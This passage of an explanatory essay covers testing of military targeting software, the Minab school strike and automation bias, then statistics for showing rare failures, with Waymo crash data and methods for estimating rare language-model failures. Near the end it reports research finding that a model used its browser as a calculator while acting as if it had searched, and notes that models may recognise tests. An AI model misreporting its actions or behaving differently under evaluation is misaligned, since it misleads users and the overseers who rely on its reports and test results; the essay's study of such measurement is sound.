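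There is an obvious reason for secrecy, because an enemy who learned that a model misses trucks under a certain kind of netting would use that netting to hide its trucks. But the Pentagon could publish an overall precision figure for a described mix of military and civilian objects without revealing such weaknesses. It could also let independent testers with security clearances see the detailed results.

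### Faster fielding with fewer testers

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had written the manual five months earlier, to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year. His memo cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, which he thought slowed the delivery of good systems to troops.

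The cut shrank the independent office that checks the test agencies' plans and reports, but the agencies still run operational tests. Programme managers under pressure to meet a deadline may be tempted to choose easy test conditions, and the office's remaining staff have less time to notice. The manual also requires testers with expertise in AI, so the loss of specialists may matter more than the number of staff lost.

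Pressure to move quickly has since increased. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while rivals kept fielding their own systems. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is also setting up the command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone efforts, and wants it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

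The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed how the department should revise its definitions. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 directive apparently still applies. Manual 5000.101 also appears to be in force, but it may change soon because agencies must bring all relevant policies into line with the memorandum.

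Officials also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which could eventually reduce the differences between programmes. The memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate", so some methods may stay secret. A Senate committee has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of a defence bill, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

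Supporters of faster fielding point out that delay can get soldiers killed. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement in which it uses autonomous systems, and that the United States cannot learn as quickly by deliberating. But CSIS proposes gaining this experience in American training exercises, where troops can compare each target the system nominates with the vehicle that was really there, so its argument supports doing more testing, sooner. Gallego is concerned that a rushed revision of the directive could shorten testing and weaken the reviews.

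Some changes could save time without lowering testing standards. CNAS recommends giving programmes shared, validated simulation tools so that they do not each have to build their own. It also suggests adapting test safety rules, because an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to be killed in a crash.

### Would better recognition spare civilians?

According to the White House memorandum, one benefit of AI is precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. This is plausible because people misidentify targets too, especially when tired or frightened. The soldiers in Bloomberg's report missed or misidentified about one tank in six. Developers can also train software to recognise ambulances and school buses, and have it warn an operator who is about to approve a strike near one. Callahan suggests testing whether planning software proposes a smaller munition or a different angle of attack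 when a clinic is nearby.

No public study seems to have measured whether military target-recognition systems reduce civilian deaths, and a lower error rate would not by itself show that they do. Suppose analysts nominate 100 targets a week and 10 of them are wrong. With new software they nominate 500, of which 4% are wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of wrong nominations has doubled to 20. Whether more civilians die depends on how many of the wrong nominations lead to strikes, and on whether the faster attacks shorten the war.

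Researchers could test whether the software helps analysts recognise targets by giving two groups the same footage, with a realistic share of civilian objects, and letting only one group use the software. They would then count the civilian objects each group nominated as targets, both per hour and per hundred nominations. If the group with the software did better, that would be good evidence that it helps people recognise objects, but not that every correctly recognised object is a lawful target. A commander would still have to judge whether the harm to nearby civilians would be excessive. Even perfect image recognition might also miss a change in a building's use, because the building can look the same from above after an army moves out and a school moves in.

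## Testing people and targeting software together

Targeting software can identify every building in a satellite image and still contribute to a strike on a school if its records list the school as a barracks and nobody checks. Most of it is decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The risk to civilians depends partly on how old the data are, how carefully people check the software's suggestions and how much time they have.

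The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, rank them and help choose the weapon, and Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it. A test of how well Maven recognises tanks would cover only a small part of this work.

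O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would have taken 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift each. The armed forces have not published how many reviewers they had. Some targets had probably been on lists for years, so staff may not have chosen all of them that day.

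### How to run such a test

Suppose an army wants to know whether its officers catch the software's mistakes. Testers prepare 500 nominated targets, of which 450 are valid and 50 contain planted errors. In some of the 50, the software has labelled a bus as a military truck. In others, it has read the image correctly, but a barracks has since become a clinic, or a note about a nearby school is in a different database. A careful officer must be able to find each error with the tools available.

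The testers then randomly assign officers who do this job to work with or without the software, and give them either ten minutes or one minute per case. They count the planted errors each group catches and the valid targets it wrongly rejects. Without the second count, an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Time per case | Software | Planted errors caught (of 50) | Valid targets rejected (of 450) |
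|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | No | 42 (84%) | 27 (6%) |
| Ten minutes | Yes | 44 (88%) | 14 (3%) |
| One minute | No | 30 (60%) | 90 (20%) |
| One minute | Yes | 20 (40%) | 18 (4%) |

In this example, the software helps officers who have plenty of time. Officers in a hurry approve nearly everything it suggests, including most of the errors. A test that allowed ten minutes per case would have missed this problem.

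The number of wrong targets that people approve also depends on how many the software nominates:

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

The number of wrong targets approved each day is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of nominations a day, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. If analysts without software nominate 40 targets a day, 10% are wrong and reviewers catch 84% of the errors, they approve 0.64 wrong targets a day. With software, analysts might nominate 400 a day, of which 5% are wrong. But if reviewers then have a minute for each and catch 40% of the errors, they approve 12 wrong targets a day. The software has halved the error rate among nominations, but the share of nominations that are wrong and get approved has nearly doubled, from 1.6% to 3%.

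Planting many errors makes a test cheaper but probably too easy. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An officer who sees one error a month may be less alert than one who finds an error in every tenth case. Airports address this by occasionally inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that staff check during ordinary shifts. An army could do the same in training exercises, but it would need a very reliable way to remove the fake targets before anyone fired at them.

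No exercise fully reproduces a war. Officers know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, and they are less tired and frightened than they would be in combat. Testers can at least recreate some of the pressure by including a commander who keeps asking for more targets.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Most students with the aid also followed at least one wrong recommendation, even though their instruments contradicted it.

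That is a very large effect, but the participants were students watching dials, and trained officers approving strikes may behave differently. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to military work, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make officers trust the software more than they should, although the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

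*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This suggests that an army can't predict how well its officers will do with new software by testing the officers and the software separately. It also suggests that a more accurate model could make human review less useful, because people would have trouble telling when to overrule it. But few of these experiments resembled military targeting.

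### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was in a building that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The building became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis, reports that the building gained a fence, three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls, and lost its watchtowers. The base next door remained a lawful target.

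The US target database still listed the school as part of the base. An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

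US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, then used this outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to prepare coordinates for the strike, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The software used to develop targets contained alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Anonymous sources quoted by Cohen in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

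Two further checks might have caught the mistake. Reviewers normally look over targets a day or two before a strike, and can ask for image recognition software to compare old and new satellite photos. Commanders can order target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a target. Neither Albergotti nor The Decoder could establish whether anyone asked for either check at Minab.

The missiles hit during morning lessons. Most accounts mention two, but Just Security counts three. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

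Estimates of deaths range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead and that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, but news reports differ on whom it includes. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* treats it as the total, while CNN reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. The lower figures are probably more accurate because they come from later, more detailed counts that nearly agree.

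The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so a more accurate missile would not have saved the children. Image recognition software with a better test score would not necessarily have saved them either. If testers had included a photo of the school and taken the answer key from the target database, software that labelled the school "military" would have been marked correct. Even if the testers had labelled the photo correctly and the software had scored well, it would have protected the school only if somebody had run it on a recent image of Minab and acted on the result.

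Tests of the whole process could have revealed these weaknesses before the war.

| Stage | What happened at Minab | A test that could reveal the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | The entry was about ten years out of date | Compare a random sample of entries with recent images |
| Sharing information | The analyst's note never reached commanders | Enter a test note in one tool and see whether it reaches the people who approve targets |
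| Warnings | Commanders bypassed them to save time | Run an exercise with outdated targets and a tight deadline, and count how many people approve |
| Final review | Nobody noticed the school | Plant buildings whose use has changed, and count how many reviewers notice |

Database audits like the one in the first row are inexpensive. If 20 entries in a random sample of 400 were wrong, the whole database's error rate would probably be between about 3% and 8%. Commanders would then know roughly how many wrong entries to expect on a list of 1,000 targets, but not which ones.

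The armed forces had also cut staff who specialised in protecting civilians. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*. Current and former officials told Allam (2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*) that the wider programme, which the Trump administration ended that year, would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. Their claim is plausible because the programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but nobody can be sure it would have caught the error at Minab.

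The armed forces may also have been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen reports that analysts would normally have reviewed all the relevant intelligence soon afterwards, but commanders had not ordered this review by early July. Sources also said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, even though other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the usual review, because the strike called for a thorough inquiry by people outside CENTCOM. CENTCOM received the findings in April. The official said the process had taken longer since then because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which needed further examination.

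### Did AI contribute?

In March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame for the strike. His sources, who included former military officials, said the base had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. They said AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

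In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Investigators had found that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates AI's role, because AI was only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

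These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In March, Just Security raised the possibility that Maven took the site from the old list and recommended it without analysing a new image. If so, people made the original error, and the software passed it on in a form that looked more reliable than it was. "Overreliance" also describes what people did. The former officials O'Connor interviewed in November said that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that people may have been unable to keep up.

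Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a "point of interest" can become a target once an officer approves it.

Investigators could settle much of this with Maven's records, which might show whether the software displayed the age of the entry, whether anyone opened a recent image and how long the reviewers spent on the site. But the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. Even with these records, investigators could not be certain that officers without Maven would have caught the error. In 1999, long before Maven existed, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated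 map.

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The AI could help if it checks a target against other sources, such as public maps or school websites, but it will probably confirm the mistake if it reads the same outdated database. Testers could test this by planting outdated entries and counting how many the AI flags and how many of those flags officers act on.

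### Should proof come before use?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argued in August 2026 that armed forces use language models for targeting without adequate tests. AI companies check whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer, but the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decisions or the laws of war. Most tests also examine the model by itself, while Shoker and Dorsey want it tested together with its data, its users, their chain of command and the speed at which they work. They also want governments to prove that such a system can operate within the law before they use it.

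There is a gap in testing. The Pentagon's testing manual excludes generative AI for now, and a model that answers questions well in a laboratory may do much worse when an officer has only seconds to read its answer. Armed forces may have run secret tests, but outsiders cannot judge them.

Shoker and Dorsey have less evidence that the systems make targeting worse. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate each target and that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. These figures give good reason to suspect that people had too little time, but they don't measure how many errors people missed. Shoker and Dorsey also don't describe an experiment on over-reliance in targeting.

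People make targeting errors without AI too, and if the software makes fewer, waiting for proof could lead to more civilian deaths. But nobody has published the error rate of human targeting, so nobody can show whether AI has raised or lowered it. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the number of civilian deaths the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025. To calculate an error rate from that number, researchers would also need to know how many targets US forces struck, and how many of the deaths followed from a misidentified target rather than from a strike on the right target that also killed bystanders.

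The lack of a baseline is a poor excuse for not testing, because an army can create one by giving the same cases to officers with and without the software. This would not prove that the software is safe in every war, but no targeting method, including the existing one, could meet that standard. A government could reasonably require that officers with the software catch at least as many errors as officers without it when working at a wartime pace. It could also cap the number of targets per reviewer at the level it had tested.

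Measures of speed can't replace this comparison. A Pentagon report claims that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. This would be a great help if the assistant found as many schools and clinics as people had, but dangerous if it missed half of them. Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, and that nobody has independently verified the report's claim.

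### The duty to verify targets

The laws of war require more than an honest belief that a target is military. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they are unsure whether a school is in military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that states widely recognise these rules as binding custom.

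What is feasible depends on time and resources. Soldiers under fire can check less than staff who have spent years preparing to strike a building. At Minab, ordinary satellite images and the school's online presence could have revealed the mistake. Just Security argues that relying on such outdated information is hard to reconcile with the duty. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated images are common in military operations, but that the first intelligence on a target is only a starting point.

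The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's conclusion that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also said the US had relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Just Security had argued in March that the known facts fell short of a war crime, since nobody seemed to have known that the building was a school. CNN later reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If that report is correct, the strike is harder to describe as an innocent mistake.

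The duty applies to every attack, so an army can't satisfy it by pointing to a low average error rate. Test results can still affect what counts as a reasonable check. A commander who knows that reviewers catch only 40% of errors when they have one minute per target can hardly treat a one-minute review as verification.

Armed forces often answer concerns about AI by saying that a human approves each target, but this doesn't show how well the human catches mistakes. Suppose an officer approves 99 of 100 nominated targets and rejects one. Her approval record would look the same whether she rejected the only mistake on the list or the list contained ten mistakes and she missed at least nine.

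David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision to strike the school, EconoTimes reports. He may well be right, but the person who decided may have seen only an entry that described a naval base.

Adding approvers does not necessarily help. If three people each independently catch half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past them all (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if all three read the same outdated entry, they may all miss the same error. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review that started from the DIA's classification would not have revealed the mistake at Minab. A third approver is therefore much more useful if they must look at a recent image before reading the entry.

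## How many tests show that a serious failure is rare

An army could run hundreds of exercises in which no officer approves a strike on a school and still make that mistake in a war. Passing tests limits how often a failure can plausibly occur, but showing a lower failure rate takes many more tests. It takes about 300 passed tests in a row to show that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, and about 300,000 to show that it fails less than once in 100,000.

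### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that a system fails any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of getting through 300 tests, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5%:

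(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. If a person needs a minute to check each answer, checking 300,000 answers takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

One failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.74/n. After 300 tests with one failure, the best estimate of the failure rate is one in 300, but the upper bound is about 1.6%, compared with 1% if there were no failures. The table shows roughly how many tests it takes to rule out a given rate.

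| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

Testers have to choose how many failures they will allow before they start testing. Suppose they plan 299 tests but extend the run to 473 if they see one failure. A system that fails 1% of the time can then pass with no failures in the first 299 tests or with only one in all 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

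The 95% also doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being safe. If a company submits 100 bad systems that each fail 1% of the time, about five will pass. Good systems can also be rejected, since one that fails only once in 1,000 uses has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 tests. The Basel backtest of banks' trading models involves the same trade-off between passing bad models and rejecting good ones.

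When testers see several failures, they can give a confidence interval, a range of failure rates compatible with the result. With 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Testers need roughly 96 failures for the interval to extend only about a fifth of the estimate to either side. If the system fails once per 100,000 uses, seeing that many failures would take about 9.6 million tests.

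Whether a failure rate is low enough depends partly on how many people use the system and on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate the number of failures. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 100 failures a day. The paper also compares three definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds any failure to refuse, and the third adds gibberish.

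### Why 3,000 tests may be worth only 30

The formula assumes that each test provides new evidence. Suppose a tester writes 30 dangerous requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the model always treats all versions of a request alike, the 3,000 tests are worth only 30, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Usually the results are only partly correlated. A standard formula for the effective number of tests is

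n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions and a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,000 tests are worth about 275.

Skipping the rewordings would miss some that make failure much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to trick the models they tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the small model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the worst of 25 paraphrases. A tester who repeated the original wording 300,000 times would probably see no failures and learn almost nothing about the risk from that paraphrase.

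Conditions in use can also differ from those in the tests. Suppose a system passes 300,000 tests, but 5% of its real use happens in conditions the tests left out, and it fails there one time in 20. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 400, which is 250 times the bound of one in 100,000 calculated from the tests.

Old test results may not apply to a model that has been retrained, so strictly the count of tests should restart at zero after each update. Checking whether the old results still apply takes many tests when failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a modest number of tests showed that failures were rare both before and after an update, but not whether the update had made them rarer.

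### How far a driverless car must drive

In 2016, it seemed almost hopeless to show through test driving that self-driving cars rarely had fatal crashes. Crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven, and Google's test fleet had covered only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

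If self-driving cars cause no deaths during a test, the test must cover 3 divided by the human death rate, or about 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

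The fleets are now much larger. Waymo, which began as Google's project, was driving more than 4 million miles a week by March 2026, according to EVwire. At that pace, a fleet would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Waymo acknowledges that this distance is still too short for a useful comparison of deaths. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. It is also slightly short of RAND's requirement of 275 million miles without a death, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

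Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. RAND estimated that detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles of driving, and Waymo reports a much larger reduction.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
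| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the baseline is exact, three crashes are compatible with a reduction of about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report confirming it, so it may have missed some. But even ten serious crashes would be 83% fewer than expected.

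### Choosing the human drivers to compare

The size of the improvement depends on which human drivers serve as the baseline. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the baseline for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

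People also fail to report many crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, its cars would appear to have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two rows of the table, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly better than they are.

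Comparing different units is an easier mistake to make. If two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so the human baseline has to count vehicles too. In 2022 the US had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a passenger might prefer to know how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver. Nobody can calculate this well, because public records don't show how many miles sober drivers travel. But the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo did a study of insurance claims that used a stricter baseline, people driving recent car models. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these drivers.

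Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data and bases its method on peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police.

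The researchers counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes judgement, but the researchers would have had to wrongly leave out about 140 to erase the difference. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

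The results for single cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should therefore not expect the national average to apply there.

### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get little snow. It also combines all software releases. Suppose older releases drove 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the latest has driven 20 million miles with 1.2 per million. The combined rate would be 0.64, barely higher than before, even though the latest release was twice as dangerous. Waymo tests each release separately before using it, but the public crash figures can't show how well that works.

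Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, how large the losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost. A car that crashes half as often as another but costs three times as much to repair could be more expensive to insure.

Crash rates also leave out harm that happens without a collision. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong even if the car hits nothing. For example, a car might drop off a passenger at night in a place where she feels unsafe, and the crash data would count that ride as a success.

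These gaps do not undermine the main finding that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. But the finding does not extend to other companies' cars, whose crash rates IIHS could not calculate because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS also considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

### Getting more from each test

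Waymo's figures describe cars already on the road. To estimate a rare failure before release, testers need methods that take fewer trials.

Testers can search for failures directly, as red teams do, but this doesn't measure how often they occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that testers may find a failure too rare to matter, or miss a common one because they searched in the wrong place.

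Testers can measure the rate of a rare failure in simulation by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases. The overall rate is one collision in a million trips, so ordinary testing would take about 3 million trips to produce three collisions. If testers instead simulate 3,000 pedestrians stepping out, they will see about 30 collisions, and can multiply the 1% by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate. The accuracy of the result depends on the simulator and on the estimate of how often pedestrians step out.

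Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The test is good evidence about the mistakes that kill people today, but it could not reveal a mistake that only a computer would make.

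When testers do not know which situations are dangerous, they can use subset simulation, which splits a rare event into steps. If one simulated trip in 100 brings the car close to a cyclist, one in 100 of those leads to late braking, and one in 100 of those ends in a collision, the overall rate is one in a million. Testers restart the simulation from the near misses at each step, so they do not have to run a million full trips. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on this method.

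Angell and colleagues applied the idea of weighted sampling to language models. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, collected harmful answers from it, and gave each answer a weight:

weight = chance that the real model gives the answer / chance that the unsafe version gives it

If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10 and the real model gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples estimates the real model's failure rate. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a rate of about one in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

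### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. They estimated each query's chance of producing a forbidden answer and fitted a trend to the ten queries with the highest chances. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest chance by a constant proportion.

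Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 10⁸ chance of producing a forbidden answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000, which is a chance of about one in 2,400. A developer could therefore predict a serious weakness from a test in which the model never gave a forbidden answer.

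When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, 72% were. Such forecasts are useful as a warning, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test, but a real attacker may change tactics.

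OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its models would misbehave with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They then used another model to check the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates for three GPT-5 models were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use.

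The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The researchers predicted that 1.7 in 100,000 answers would involve "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the environment ChatGPT runs in. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how the answers were generated, which they say they have since addressed.

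Overall, the simulation worked about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, because many rates had barely changed. It was more useful when rates did change, predicting the right direction 84% of the time for misbehaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, but the zero-failure bound still applies when they are replayed. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including one.

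### Why wars and financial crises are harder

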